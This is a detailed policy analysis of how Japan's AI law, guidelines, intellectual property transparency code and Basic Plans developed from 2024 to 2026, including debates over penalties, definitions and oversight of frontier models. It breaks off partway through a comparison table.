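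The AI Strategy Council and its study group wanted a law to support two kinds of inquiry. In routine inquiries, officials would gather information on how companies develop, supply and use AI, and tell the public what it needed to know. For models that many people use every day, this would include information about safety, transparency and supply chain risks. Officials would open the second kind of inquiry after a serious problem, such as a violation of people's rights, or when there were signs that one was likely. The government would establish the cause, give the companies guidance or advice, and publish its findings.

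The group proposed that the law let the government ask Japanese and foreign companies for information and other cooperation. Officials could make requests of foreign companies through a Japanese branch or representative. To prevent arbitrary use of the power, the group asked the government to respect due process and privacy, protect trade secrets and avoid making companies afraid to act. It did not propose inspections or penalties for companies that refused.

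Such a power would have helped only partly in the party experts' two scenarios. It would have given officials the legal basis they had lacked for questioning an unfamiliar foreign developer. But the American company in the other scenario could still have dealt first with authorities that could compel it to answer, because Japan could only request answers.

The May 2024 paper had relied partly on the fact that both Europe and the United States were placing some duties on large models. President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, but this cannot explain the group's choice, because the group had already approved its draft. Jiji Press had also already reported the draft's call for limited regulation in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024).

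### Disagreements in the minutes and public comments

At the study group's December meeting, one member opposed penalties as a first step because they would draw attention to the fine detail of each duty, according to the published minutes, which do not name speakers (AI制度研究会, 2024). The member preferred a flexible system that the government could strengthen with experience. Another said that hard law made a big difference to foreign companies, and that the debate should also consider consumer protection. Several worried about the duty to provide information. They wanted it to be clear and limited, and expected companies to ask how much they would have to disclose.

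At the joint session, a member concerned with consumer problems asked for strict regulation of AI-enabled fraud, saying that the technology was moving much faster than the law. A member who spoke up for business wanted to start from existing law and guidelines and identify the gaps industry by industry before debating binding rules. Another asked ministries to check whether employers' use of AI in hiring already broke the law. The minutes of the two December meetings do not record anyone asking for model developers to be designated.

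The public consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 companies and other organizations. The council and study group's secretariat reported that individuals mainly wanted regulation with penalties, disclosure of training data, and protection against deepfakes. Many were angry that developers used creative works without permission, and some complained that the study group had not heard from the people whose works AI was trained on. Organizations mostly wanted limits on government inquiries, clearer definitions, and consistency with foreign rules. The comment counts are not a poll, since individuals could send several comments each.

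Industry disagreed about which models to cover. JEITA, the electronics industry association, wanted Japan to stay consistent with other countries, including on training compute. The AI Governance Association agreed with the draft that size was an unreliable guide to performance, and wanted any rule to take account of a model's use and the sensitivity of its training data. Meta complained that the draft did not make clear which factors would count. It wanted the government to justify any criteria that other countries did not use, partly because unpredictable rules could hold back open-source AI.

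Respondents also disagreed about penalties. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, argued that penalties would discourage research and that legal duties would be effective enough without them. SoftBank focused on equal treatment, warning that foreign companies might accept the risk of punishment and exploit grey areas, putting Japanese rivals at a disadvantage.

The secretariat made some changes but did not add penalties. It expanded the topics for the future government guidelines to include reducing inappropriate outputs, sharing information about risks and making training data suitably transparent. It also filled one of the two gaps in the draft's list of laws. The draft had named no statute for harmful interactions between people and AI, such as a suicide after intense conversations with a chatbot. After a member of the public commented, the secretariat added the Basic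 Act on Suicide Prevention, which is mainly about public policy and does not require chatbot developers to test their products.

### What the interim report left out

The following parts of the February 2024 outline are missing from the interim report, which the government used as the basis for the AI Promotion Act:

- designation of foundation model developers by the scale and purpose of their models, and the possible duty to notify the state
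- the seven duties as legal obligations, and the industry standards and codes that would have spelled them out
- regular reports by designated developers on their compliance, and published state reviews of those reports
- the power to demand corrections, require reports after a failure or incident, and inspect a developer's premises
- surcharges and criminal penalties.

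## 2025: an AI law that defines AI technology but not AI models

About three weeks after the AI Strategy Council and its study group published their interim report, the cabinet approved a bill based on it. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer who later joined the government's expert panel on AI, dates the approval to 28 February 2025 in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), a Nishimura & Asahi law firm newsletter. The Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May. Most of it took effect on 4 June, and the chapters on the national AI plan and the AI Strategic Headquarters followed on 1 September. None of the Act's 28 articles carries a penalty.

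Most of the Act's articles give work to the government, which has to support research, share large computers and datasets, train specialists and teach the public about AI. In a one-page summary of the Act, the government said a new law was needed because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many people were anxious about it. The Cabinet Office had connected these two problems in *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), a paper it wrote in January for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the cabinet. The paper cited a 2024 survey in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt more worry. The paper concluded that Japan had to reduce people's fears if it wanted more of them to use AI. However, the survey can't establish that fear kept people from using AI, since using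 it may also calm people.

### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 defines "AI-related technology", but the Act does not define an AI model, a general-purpose model or a frontier model. The government's English version of the definition, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), is hard to follow, so the table below follows the Japanese. For each element of the definition, the table gives the drafters' explanation alongside two examples, a simple spam filter and a frontier model.

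| Element | What the drafters meant | Spam filter | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Intellectual work only, not the bare use of the senses | Picks out words in an email | Interprets text, images and code |
| Inference | Wider than "prediction", the word in the law on self-driving vehicles | Estimates the chance that the email is junk | Draws conclusions on almost any subject |
| Judgment | Judgment on any subject, because the definition names no task | Labels the email | Chooses an answer or an action |
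| Technology needed to substitute for these human abilities | Machine learning, deep learning and language processing, for example | A small machine-learning model | A very large one |
| Technology for systems that process input in this way and output a result | Also chips that speed up training, data cleaning and watermarks | The mail program around the filter | The chatbot and the chips used in training |

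Both examples meet every element of the definition. The drafters counted machine learning in general, and spam filtering is a textbook use of it, though someone might object that a spam filter hardly replaces human cognition, inference and judgment. A 2016 law on the use of data had defined AI by "learning, inference and judgment". The drafters thought that wording left the functions unclear, so they started instead from what people do, and the new definition does not mention learning. A program that follows hand-written rules could therefore arguably qualify.

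The definition also gives a regulator no distinct items to count, because a technology lacks the release date, owner and test results that a model or service has.

### Why the definition is so broad

The drafters wrote that they mainly had general-purpose AI in mind. They took their approach from two older laws, which describe a human ability and then the technology that substitutes for it. The law on road vehicles does this for driving, and a 2024 law on smart farming does it for agriculture. Because general-purpose AI has no single task, the drafters did not specify one, so the definition covers both general-purpose AI and AI specialised for one task.

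The drafters also wanted one law to cover everything from basic research to everyday use. In their view, Japan's basic law on science and innovation dealt only with research, and its basic law on digital society dealt only with the use of information. Research, model development and commercial use overlap in AI, and the drafters thought a plan for one stage would fail if another was neglected. So they wanted the government to be able to plan for chips, data and watermarks as well as models. They modelled the bill on a 2014 law that does the same for health and medical research.

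A broad definition does little harm for this purpose, because the worst result of including too much is an unfocused plan. It becomes a problem only when lawmakers attach duties to it, because everyone it covers then has to comply. FPF suggests that lawmakers chose a non-technical definition so that it would last, and notes that they did not adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, which inspired the one in the EU's AI Act.

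To justify public spending on supercomputers under Article 12, the drafters wrote that the quality of an AI system is generally proportional to the resources that go into it. A month later, the interim report expressed doubt that performance still depended on scale. The two statements are compatible, since a general tendency can justify a subsidy and still be too imprecise for a legal threshold. As the ruling party's 2023 white paper had done, the drafters used computing power to justify spending but not to set a legal threshold.

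### What companies have to do

According to One Asia Lawyers, Article 7 is effectively the only article addressed to companies. It applies to a "utilization business operator", meaning anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI-related technology, or to use the technology in business. This class includes the developers, providers and business users defined in the AI Guidelines for Business. OpenAI therefore has the same two duties as a bakery that uses ChatGPT to write its advertisements.

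The Act gives businesses a duty to endeavour to become more efficient and create new industries through the active use of AI. It also says they "must" cooperate with national and local government measures, while universities, other research institutes and citizens need only endeavour to cooperate. The drafters explained that they chose the stronger wording for businesses because businesses put research to use in society, and did not mention investigations.

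The duty in Article 7 can reasonably be read to include answering officials' questions, because the Act lists research and studies under Article 16 among the government's basic measures. But Article 7 does not specify which documents a company must hand over, how quickly, or whether it may withhold trade secrets. Article 25 is no firmer, as it lets the AI Strategic Headquarters ask people outside government for cooperation, which the drafters expected to mean hearings with experts.

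Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines consistent with international norms, but it puts no duty on companies. The drafters named the Hiroshima principles and code as examples of these norms, and argued that non-binding guidelines were enough because the norms do not require countries to adopt legally binding rules.

### How far Article 16 reaches

Under Article 16, the government collects information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad. The drafters had questionnaires in mind for this. The government also analyses cases in which developing or using AI for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods led to violations of people's rights and interests, and considers countermeasures. It then gives companies and others guidance, advice or information, or takes "other necessary measures".

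*Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that the scope of "other necessary measures" is unclear and suggests that companies may want to follow the government's guidelines to avoid such measures. This probably overstates the power, because the drafters' own examples were public warnings, changes to the government's support for AI and reviews of existing rules, and Japanese officials need specific statutory authority to issue a binding order. A public warning could perhaps name a company, which would come close to the "name and shame" mechanism that FPF described, but the Act does not expressly provide for it.

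The article is also unclear about how early officials can act. The Japanese text refers to analyzing cases in which a violation has already occurred. The drafters likewise described investigations after an incident, but they also expected the government to warn people about possible violations.

Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for the bill, interpreted it more broadly the day before it passed. Komeito lawmaker Toshiko Takeya had asked whether the bill could help prevent people from using generative AI to make child sexual abuse images or intimate images of others. Kiuchi replied that where existing laws were hard to apply and people's rights might be violated, the government expected to investigate under Article 16 and give guidance and advice. *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, from the parliamentary guide 国会まるごとナビ, points out that his answer set no deadline for removing images or helping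 victims, and no test for when an investigation should lead to a new law.

Kiuchi's reading is more useful for harms that officials can already describe than for a model with dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused. The drafters gave the example of someone who trains a model on data about computer viruses so that people without expertise can make malware, which is a wrongful purpose. A developer whose general-purpose model picks up the same ability from ordinary training has no such purpose, and whether its method is "inappropriate" would depend on how much testing officials think it should have done. Officials could still study the model as part of a trend, but the company might see no reason to share its test results with them.

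### The review clause

A supplementary article requires the government to review how the Act works in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary, but sets no date for the review. The drafters borrowed the wording from a food safety law and explained that the review was for risks that had not yet appeared. Once such risks appeared or seemed likely to, the government was to consider changes, including legislation. By this account, the government can change the law before anyone is harmed, even if its power to look into a particular company is less certain.

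The government used the clause quickly. The 2026 working group met less than 14 months after the whole Act came into force, and Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes its review as following the clause.

### The guidelines of December 2025

The Headquarters adopted the Article 13 guidelines on 19 December 2025. According to the minutes, ministers approved the draft unchanged at its third meeting, which was scheduled for ten minutes. Before that, the public had a week in November to comment on an outline and a week in December to comment on the full text. The Japan Association of New Economy supported the voluntary approach, but objected that a government relying on industry's cooperation should not give it only about a week to respond, and asked for about a month.

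In the guidelines, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), the government asks businesses that develop and provide AI products and services, including overseas businesses, to do five things:

- manage risks throughout an AI product's life, with senior management involved
- explain, within reasonable limits, where training data and outputs come from, and tell users about the AI's limits, prohibited uses and reliability
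- assess how people could misuse the AI for crimes such as cyberattacks and fraud, take suitable measures, and reduce false, biased and otherwise inappropriate output
- plan how to keep a service running, or restore it quickly, if a system fails
- keep up a dialogue with copyright holders and others whose data they use.

Research institutes should do the same when they provide their AI to others. The most specific requests concern training data. The Headquarters wants developers and providers to show the websites on which an answer is based, and to respond as far as possible when someone asks them to disclose training data. Even if the data are a trade secret, it expects a company to consider the request sincerely and discuss it.

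A company that only uses AI in its own work gets much less advice. It should follow the general principles for everyone, such as respecting privacy, preventing unjustified discrimination and leaving the final decision on how to use AI to a person. Citizens should obey the law, check the source and accuracy of information, and avoid spreading disinformation. National and local governments should lead by using AI themselves, and each ministry should appoint an AI governance officer.

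The Headquarters deliberately set no single standard of "appropriateness". It wants each organisation to do what suits its size, its position, the risks of its AI and current technology. According to the minutes of the expert panel's December meeting, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第3回）議事概要* (2025), panel member Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC expected this to leave businesses asking what level was enough and what they had to change.

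According to Clifford Chance, if an AI incident leads to a dispute, a company that has carried out the measures recommended in the guidelines can use this to help show that its directors fulfilled their duties. This gives boards a reason to follow the guidelines, especially where a lawsuit is likely.

### Whether the guidelines single out advanced models

The guidelines cite the Hiroshima code for developers of advanced AI systems in a footnote, as one example of the international norms that businesses should use. Another footnote mentions the Hiroshima reporting framework as a possible way to manage risks. In a third, the guidelines describe combining internal and independent outside testing, including red-teaming, as desirable. They do not mention biological weapons or the protection of model weights, both of which the Hiroshima code covers.

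The Headquarters asks more of businesses whose AI has "significant social impact", but only about data. It says they should endeavour to consider ways of returning benefits to copyright holders and others, and of letting creative people work without worry. This is the only passage that treats powerful companies differently, and it neither addresses what their models can do nor defines "significant social impact".

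Naoto Ikegai, a law professor on the panel and one of the five experts behind the ruling party's 2024 outline, had wanted a separate tier. At the meeting on 4 November, he called for more specific guidance and a system of progress reports for model providers and for AI that greatly affects people's lives, using the Hiroshima code as a reference. The minutes, *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第２回）議事概要* (2025), also record that Jun Okada, another of the five, thought the draft leaned too far towards developers and should make clearer which points mattered to developers, providers and users. Naganuma asked for short guidelines in line with those abroad, because duties specific to Japan would raise costs for international companies.

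The final text is closer to what Naganuma wanted. It has no progress reports, and it mostly addresses developers and providers together. Under the principle of proportion, a frontier developer should still do more than a small company, but the developer decides how much more. The government has circulated the text widely. In March 2026, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass it on to member hospitals, few of which will train a large model.

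### What happened when the government asked questions

Very little is public about how the government has used Article 16. The main evidence is the 2026 working group's outline of 18 November. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the group wrote that the government had made inquiries under the article and that some businesses had not cooperated. It did not name the businesses or say which inquiries they had ignored.

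This is limited evidence of how common the problem is. Some companies might also have had understandable reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or doubting that the duty to cooperate covered them. The group itself accepted that much of the technology behind high-performance models is confidential. The episode does show that the Act sets no consequence for refusing. Officials can give guidance, but companies can ignore it.

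The group concluded that the government must be able to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur.

### Was a promotion law enough?

The government had good reason to worry about the slow spread of AI. FPF cites a Stanford University ranking that put Japan twelfth in the world for private investment in AI. Strict duties for everyone covered by Article 2 would have applied to hospitals, shops and chip makers, and some would probably have delayed using AI. It is less clear how much a light law helps, as FPF cautions that investment also depends on data, computing power, skilled people and ease of doing business.

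Officials could also approach companies under the Act without first deciding which models were dangerous. If every company had answered, the government could have learned what it needed with little burden on anyone. The review clause has no waiting period, so the voluntary approach need not last long if it fails.

The study group's test for binding rules was whether voluntary effort is enough. To judge that, officials have to know which dangers developers look for, what they find and whether they delay a release because of it. Under the Act, officials learn this only from companies that are willing to tell them. Careful companies are more likely to answer, so the replies may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

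Members of the expert panel raised part of this problem before the guidelines were final. On 5 December 2025, Ikegai asked the government to monitor how far companies followed the guidelines, clarify how the guidelines related to Article 16, and set up a forum for dialogue with the most influential businesses. Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, also called for monitoring and warned that without concrete measures the guidelines would remain empty talk. She wanted to strengthen the guidelines first and consider changes to the law in parallel. She also said AISI had too few staff and too little money compared with similar institutes abroad, and wanted to double both.

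The Act's drafters wrote that large American technology companies dominated basic AI research and kept information about it private. They used this to argue for funding more basic research in Japan, but did not propose giving the government access to what the companies knew about their own models.

The case for promoting AI explains why the Act has no broad duties, but it is a weaker argument against giving the government a binding right to question the few developers of the most capable models. A hospital's decision to buy an AI system hardly depends on whether OpenAI must answer the Cabinet Office's questions. Companies reasonably feared open-ended questions and the exposure of trade secrets, but lawmakers could have addressed many of these fears by limiting the right to a small group of developers and a short list of subjects. They would have needed a legal definition of the models that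 worried them, because a reporting duty backed by a penalty and based only on Article 2 would also have applied to a bakery that uses AI.

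## December 2025 to August 2026: the code for generative AI developers and providers

Under the Article 13 guidelines of December 2025, companies should sincerely consider requests for information about training data, but the guidelines did not specify who could request which information. A week after they appeared, the Cabinet Office opened a consultation on a more specific generative AI code that covered intellectual property and transparency. The government adopted the final version of this Principle Code on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*.

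The code is voluntary and works on a "comply or explain" basis, meaning that a company either follows a principle or publishes its reason for not doing so. The Cabinet Office borrowed this method from stewardship codes for institutional investors. Clients who dislike an investor's explanation can move their money elsewhere, but an illustrator who dislikes an AI company's explanation has no comparable way to put pressure on it.

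### Who counts as a developer or provider

The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, defines generative AI as AI based on models that can generate text, images, programs or other content. It applies to two roles:

- A generative AI developer is responsible for building a generative AI system and has, in substance, provided that system to the public.
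- A generative AI provider offers the public a service that incorporates a generative AI system into an application, product, existing system or business process.

In the Japanese text of the August draft, "the public" means either people in general or a large number of identified people. The developer and provider roles resemble those in the AI Guidelines for Business, but the draft has no business user role. The roles depend on the kind of technology and what someone does with it, and they can apply to individuals as well as companies. There is no threshold for training compute, test scores, revenue or number of users, so a hobbyist who puts a small image generator online is a developer, as is OpenAI.

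These broad definitions suit the subject, because a small model trained on one illustrator's drawings may imitate them as well as a frontier model could. But they don't help identify models with dangerous abilities. According to the Cabinet Office's summary of the public comments, one respondent wanted to start with businesses that mainly develop and supply foundation models, and another wanted duties to increase with risk. The Cabinet Office adopted neither idea.

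It made exceptions based on a company's work and data instead. A contractor that handles only part of the development or service for another generative AI business is normally outside the code, as is anyone who does research without offering a system to the public. Private systems can also be exempt. For example, a supplier is outside the code if it adapts a licensed model for one hospital using only that hospital's data, and the system generates answers only from those data. The hospital can offer the resulting chatbot to its own patients without becoming a provider.

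The code usually covers a supplier that sells a specialised system to many hospitals, but only for what the supplier has added to the general model. The general model's developer is supposed to deal with the rest. The code also exempts industry-specific systems that are very unlikely to produce infringing content, such as those that almost always output statistics.

The code applies to companies headquartered anywhere if they offer their systems or services to Japan, which includes making them available to Japanese citizens. It therefore covers the large American developers, but compliance is voluntary.

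### What companies should publish

Under Principle 1, developers and providers should publish an outline of the following on their websites:

- the model's name, version, release history, architecture, terms of use and training method
- the types of data used for training and testing, including any documents the system searches when it answers, and whether the data came from the web, other companies, public datasets or artificial generation
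- the names and purposes of their crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically), the period of collection, and any use of other companies' crawlers
- how people can trace decisions made during development and use, and who is responsible for them.

They should also report how they protect intellectual property. The Cabinet Office wants their crawlers to respect paywalls and robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not access. Companies should avoid pirate sites, keep training logs for a certain period, and take technically feasible steps to prevent infringing output and mark the origin of content. They also need a contact point for rights holders.

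An outline can reveal very little. In the Cabinet Office's draft examples of disclosure, the entry for a model's architecture is "Transformer architecture", which would fit most large language models. Some respondents complained that the examples did not identify any dataset. Principle 1 also does not cover the results of safety tests, so a frontier developer could follow it completely without revealing whether its model can help with a cyberattack.

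### Answering rights holders and users

Principle 2 is for people who are taking legal action, or preparing to, over their rights in works such as manga, music, films or games. Their lawyers can ask on their behalf. A request has to meet three conditions:

1. It gives the company sufficient reason to believe that legal action is under way or in preparation.
2. It states what the answer is for, and the requester promises not to use it for anything else.
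3. It supplies a web address or similar information and explains why the requester is asking this company about it.

The company should then say whether the address was in its training or testing data, if it can easily check. A typical question, according to the Cabinet Office, is whether the crawler targeted a website's domain or whether data obtained from third parties came from it. A footnote rules out using the procedure to ask whether a particular work was in the data. There is no deadline, but the company should reply promptly, within a reasonable period. It may charge a fee or limit the number of requests to prevent abuse, as long as this does not discourage people from asking.

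Principle 3 lets users check something they made with the company's AI. Suppose a user generates an image and then finds a similar one on a website. The user sends the company the generated image, the prompt and the website's address, and explains the purpose of the request. The company should then say whether the address was in its data. The user must promise not to use the answer in a lawsuit, mediation or other dispute procedure, so this principle is mainly useful to someone deciding whether an image is safe to publish.

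### How a company can decline

A company can decline all or part of any principle if it explains why. Under Principles 2 and 3, evidence that disclosure is technically impossible counts as an explanation. If a company replies that it has no procedure for handling requests, it should also give a date by which it will have one. If it cites a restriction in its terms of service, it must explain why the restriction exists.

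The code does not require companies to reveal trade secrets or information about safety and security. But a company that receives a request under Principle 2 or 3 should discuss it before refusing on grounds of secrecy, as under the Article 13 guidelines.

On 18 August, a member speaking for start-ups asked about cost at the government's expert panel on intellectual property in the AI era (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026). Officials replied that they could hardly accept cost alone as an explanation, but they don't review explanations, so a company could still give that reason.

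### An illustrator asks where her drawings went

Suppose an illustrator in Osaka posts drawings on her website and finds a shop selling AI-generated posters that closely resemble them. She is preparing to sue the shop, whose advertising names the image generator it used. The same company trained the model and runs the generator.

She sends the company the address of the page with her drawings, describes the planned lawsuit and the posters, and promises to use the answer only for that case. The company checks its records and replies that its crawler collected pages from her domain. This helps her because a copyright claim in Japan depends on both how similar the works are and whether the later one relied on hers. The reply does not prove that the model learned from a particular drawing. It would help her much less if she had posted her work on a large social network, because that domain would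 also host millions of other people's pictures.

If she were planning to sue the developer, she would be less likely to get an answer. The Cabinet Office lets companies decide how to respond when they are the opposing party, because the answer could affect their legal strategy.

If the posters came from an app whose maker only licenses the model and has never seen its training data, the maker may be unable to answer her. It should then give her the name of the model's developer, and she has to send a second request there. In one of the Cabinet Office's draft examples for Principle 1, a company declines to name the firm that licensed a model to it, partly because of a confidentiality agreement. If the app company gave the same reason under Principle 2, she would not know whom to ask next. She could still go to court, where a party to a lawsuit can question the other side or ask the judge to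 order the production of documents.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

The consultation ran until 26 January 2026 and drew 2,161 comments. Respondents included 99 companies and other organizations. The panel's minutes for 23 April (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026) list submissions from publishers, broadcasters, record companies and the electronics industry.

Organizations of rights holders broadly welcomed the draft, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Many respondents to the consultation wanted it to go further and asked for binding rules and penalties, or for legislation if enough companies ignored the code. Some wanted companies to disclose training data down to individual web addresses. One pointed out that creators need the information before they start preparing a lawsuit, because it helps them decide whether to sue.

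The government kept the code voluntary. One consultation comment had said that companies had no incentive to hand over information that could be used against them. At the August meeting, panel member Jun Okada, one of the experts behind the ruling party's 2024 outline, doubted that companies would voluntarily answer requests under Principle 2 once a dispute had begun or was close. Officials replied that some companies abroad had disclosed information without a court process forcing them to. The officials said they would watch how the code worked and consider legislation if necessary.

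AI companies objected mainly to the exposure of trade secrets, the workload and the code's unclear scope. The Japan Internet Providers Association argued that a model's architecture and design were technical intellectual property. The Japan Association of New Economy asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the code was based on and what would count as a good enough explanation. It also wanted companies to be able to use their existing reports instead of a new form of disclosure. Others thought that Hiroshima reports and published model documentation already served the purpose of Principle 1. Baker McKenzie wrote that industry-led AI governance groups were also concerned that companies following the code would bear costs that others avoided.

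One respondent called Principle 2 technically unrealistic because a model does not store its original training data, so nobody can trace an output to a single source. This is a good reason not to ask which drawing a model drew on to produce a poster, but a less convincing objection to asking whether a crawler visited a website, since a company may be able to check its records. The code also expects an answer only if checking is easy.

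The Cabinet Office accepted many of the industry's points. The table compares the final text with the office's consultation draft, *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | August 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Comply or explain, with no express statement that the code is non-binding | Expressly not legally binding |
| Confidential information | No forced disclosure; trade secrets are the only example | No forced disclosure of trade secrets or safety and security information, repeated under each principle |
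| Contractors | Providers include firms that test, connect or support AI systems | Normally exempt if they do only part of the work for another generative AI business |
| Private systems | Exempt if they use one person's or company's data and only that person or company uses them | Exemption extended to corporate groups and to limited circles such as customers |
| Training method | Includes parameter settings and the basis for decisions | Those details removed |
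| Open-source software | Licence details can replace disclosures that are difficult to make | No exception |
| EU AI Act | Named as a reference | Reference removed |
| Government incentives | Expected for companies, based on their disclosures | Promise removed |

Officials said they had removed the reference to the EU's AI Act because its binding transparency duties could cause misunderstandings about the voluntary code. They dropped the open-source exception after both companies and rights holders questioned it. Some respondents feared that a company could retrain an open-source model on its own data and then use the exception to avoid questions about that data.

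The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the narrower coverage and the wording on trade secrets. The final text still cites no article of the AI Promotion Act as its basis. Panel members found the exceptions hard to follow and asked why a system that hardly ever produces infringing content should be exempt only if it serves a particular industry. Officials answered that a wider exception might let companies escape the code unfairly, and promised to work on an FAQ.

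### What happens to a company that ignores the code

A company that ignores the code faces no penalty, but it does not appear on the Cabinet Office's public list of businesses that have accepted it. To get on the list, a company publishes its statement and files a notification. According to the official notification form, the Cabinet Office checks only that the company is in business and has put the required information online. Officials do not compare that information with the code or answer outsiders' questions about it.

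The list could matter more if other organizations used it in their decisions. One respondent hoped that companies would consult the disclosures when choosing an AI supplier. Yosuke Okada, a panel member who heads the AI company ABEJA, found the revised text easier to comply with. He still asked the government not to let it become an excessive obstacle in public tenders or stock exchange listings, though rights holders might welcome that pressure.

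Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that some Japanese users doubted businesses, especially the big overseas AI companies, would follow a code without penalties. The first filings only partly support these doubts. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* that the Cabinet Office began accepting notifications on 26 October and that five companies filed that day, including Google and SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer. But Google and ABEJA said they would not answer rights holders' enquiries about individual web addresses. If the illustrator's posters had come from Google's AI, she could read Google's general account of its training data, but she could not use the code to get an answer about her own website.

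## Spring and summer 2026: high-performance AI becomes a policy category

The generative AI code does not single out the most capable models. While the Cabinet Office was revising the code, politicians and other officials began to treat those models separately, mainly because of what they could do in a cyberattack. The government set out its policy on them in the AI Basic Plan, the national plan that the AI Promotion Act requires. The cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025 and the second on 14 July 2026. A Basic Plan assigns work to ministries but imposes no duties on companies.

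### The first Basic Plan

The first plan has four main parts, on using AI, developing it, governing it and adapting society to it. In its English translation of the plan, the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) presents it as a "strategic offensive" in a market that increasingly values industry-specific applications as well as foundation models.

The government singled out deepfakes as a risk and promised to study them, along with AI's effects on people's lives, under Article 16. It also promised that AISI would evaluate AI models and that officials would use the results to understand the risks and take any necessary measures. The Cabinet Office reprinted these passages in *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), an April discussion paper. They cover AI models in general and do not treat especially capable ones as a separate group.

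The government said it would immediately roughly double AISI's staff, as AISI's head had requested earlier that month, with the size of Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office was still looking for a way to give AISI stable funding.

### Plans to test frontier AI

Between 18 February and 30 March, a Cabinet Office working group met three times to discuss what a larger AISI should do. According to the Cabinet Office's discussion paper, the group gave AISI three aims: to help reliable AI products spread, to speed up innovation through international standards, and to help prevent events that threaten national security.

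The group wanted AISI to test whether people could misuse new AI with serious consequences. AISI would build a test environment with partners such as its parent agency and NICT, a national research institute for communications technology. It would then evaluate "frontier AI" (フロンティアAI), which the group did not define, starting with language models and moving on to agents and physical AI. The group expected AISI to test new products from companies that had signed cooperation agreements, so a developer could avoid testing by not signing.

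AISI would also collect reports of AI incidents and share them with the government's cybersecurity, national security and defence bodies. It would give technical support to inquiries under Article 16, and advise on policies to stop companies from developing or distributing AI that could cause serious harm through misuse or malfunction.

Members had doubts about such a long list. One thought it was debatable whether AISI should deal with national security at all, and expected it to provide technical support. Another asked how much AISI could achieve by any given date, even with more resources. The group also wanted AISI to use Japan's security clearance system to protect sensitive information, and wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for AISI's work.

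### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. The model could, by itself, find large numbers of unknown flaws in widely used software. With such a model, an attacker could exploit a flaw before the software's maker knew about it, while a defender could find and repair it first.

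On 19 June, the Japanese government released a draft of its second Basic Plan, *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026). Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) that officials had models such as Mythos in mind when they wrote about the growing risk of cyberattacks. The draft relied mainly on stronger defences. Under a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, the government would warn operators of critical infrastructure, starting with fields such as finance and then extending the work to others, and train specialists. It would use high-performance AI to look for flaws in important government systems and urge software vendors to find and fix their own flaws early. It also planned closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers.

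The draft's introduction and governance section do not name Mythos or Anthropic, and neither does the plan the cabinet adopted in July. Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial website, reported that the draft named Anthropic's model, but the site may have mistaken Jiji's explanation for the government's own words. A general term will outlast any one product, but ministries will have to work out which other models the government is worried about.

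### The ruling party asks for penalties

The Liberal Democratic Party had been more direct a month earlier. The Japanese edition of its white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May. The English edition, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), discusses Mythos by name, along with a cyber-espionage operation that Anthropic announced in November 2025, in which AI carried out most of the attack. The party wanted the National Cybersecurity Office to lead a government-wide effort to protect banks and critical infrastructure from AI like Mythos. It also wanted officials to routinely study the safety documents that developers publish about their models.

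The party used two terms for important AI and defined neither. It wanted Japan to lead talks among governments on when to audit "particularly powerful models that could pose threats to society" and how to contain any that did. Within Japan, it wanted the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of AI "of particularly high importance as social infrastructure" should have to report on their safety arrangements.

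These terms could cover different models. A chatbot that half the country uses at work might count as social infrastructure without being unusually dangerous. Mythos was dangerous enough for Anthropic to withhold it, but it had so few users that it was hardly social infrastructure in Japan. A reporting duty that applied only to social infrastructure could therefore have missed the model that worried the party most.

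The party took the idea of safety reports from the legal experts' outline of February 2024. It called that outline the foundation of the AI Promotion Act, although the Act left out the outline's duties and penalties for model developers.

On Article 16, the party asked the Cabinet Office to consider stronger measures, "including penalties", against "bad-faith operators" that ignored its requests. It argued that in an emergency Japan must not get less information than the United States, Europe and China, which have broad legal powers over AI. It also rejected the usual practice of starting work on a law only after a serious accident, arguing that AI was changing too quickly.

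The argument about information is strong where a foreign developer must answer other governments but can ignore Japan's. "Bad faith" is a harder test to apply, because a company may refuse to answer because it has something to hide or because officials have asked for trade secrets without explaining how they will protect them. The party did not explain how officials would tell the difference.

### "High-performance" or "frontier"?

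The cabinet adopted the second plan on 14 July. The Cabinet Office's English translation, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), replaces the June draft's "high-performance AI" with "highly capable frontier AI". The table compares the wording of each document.

| Document | Words for the most capable models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
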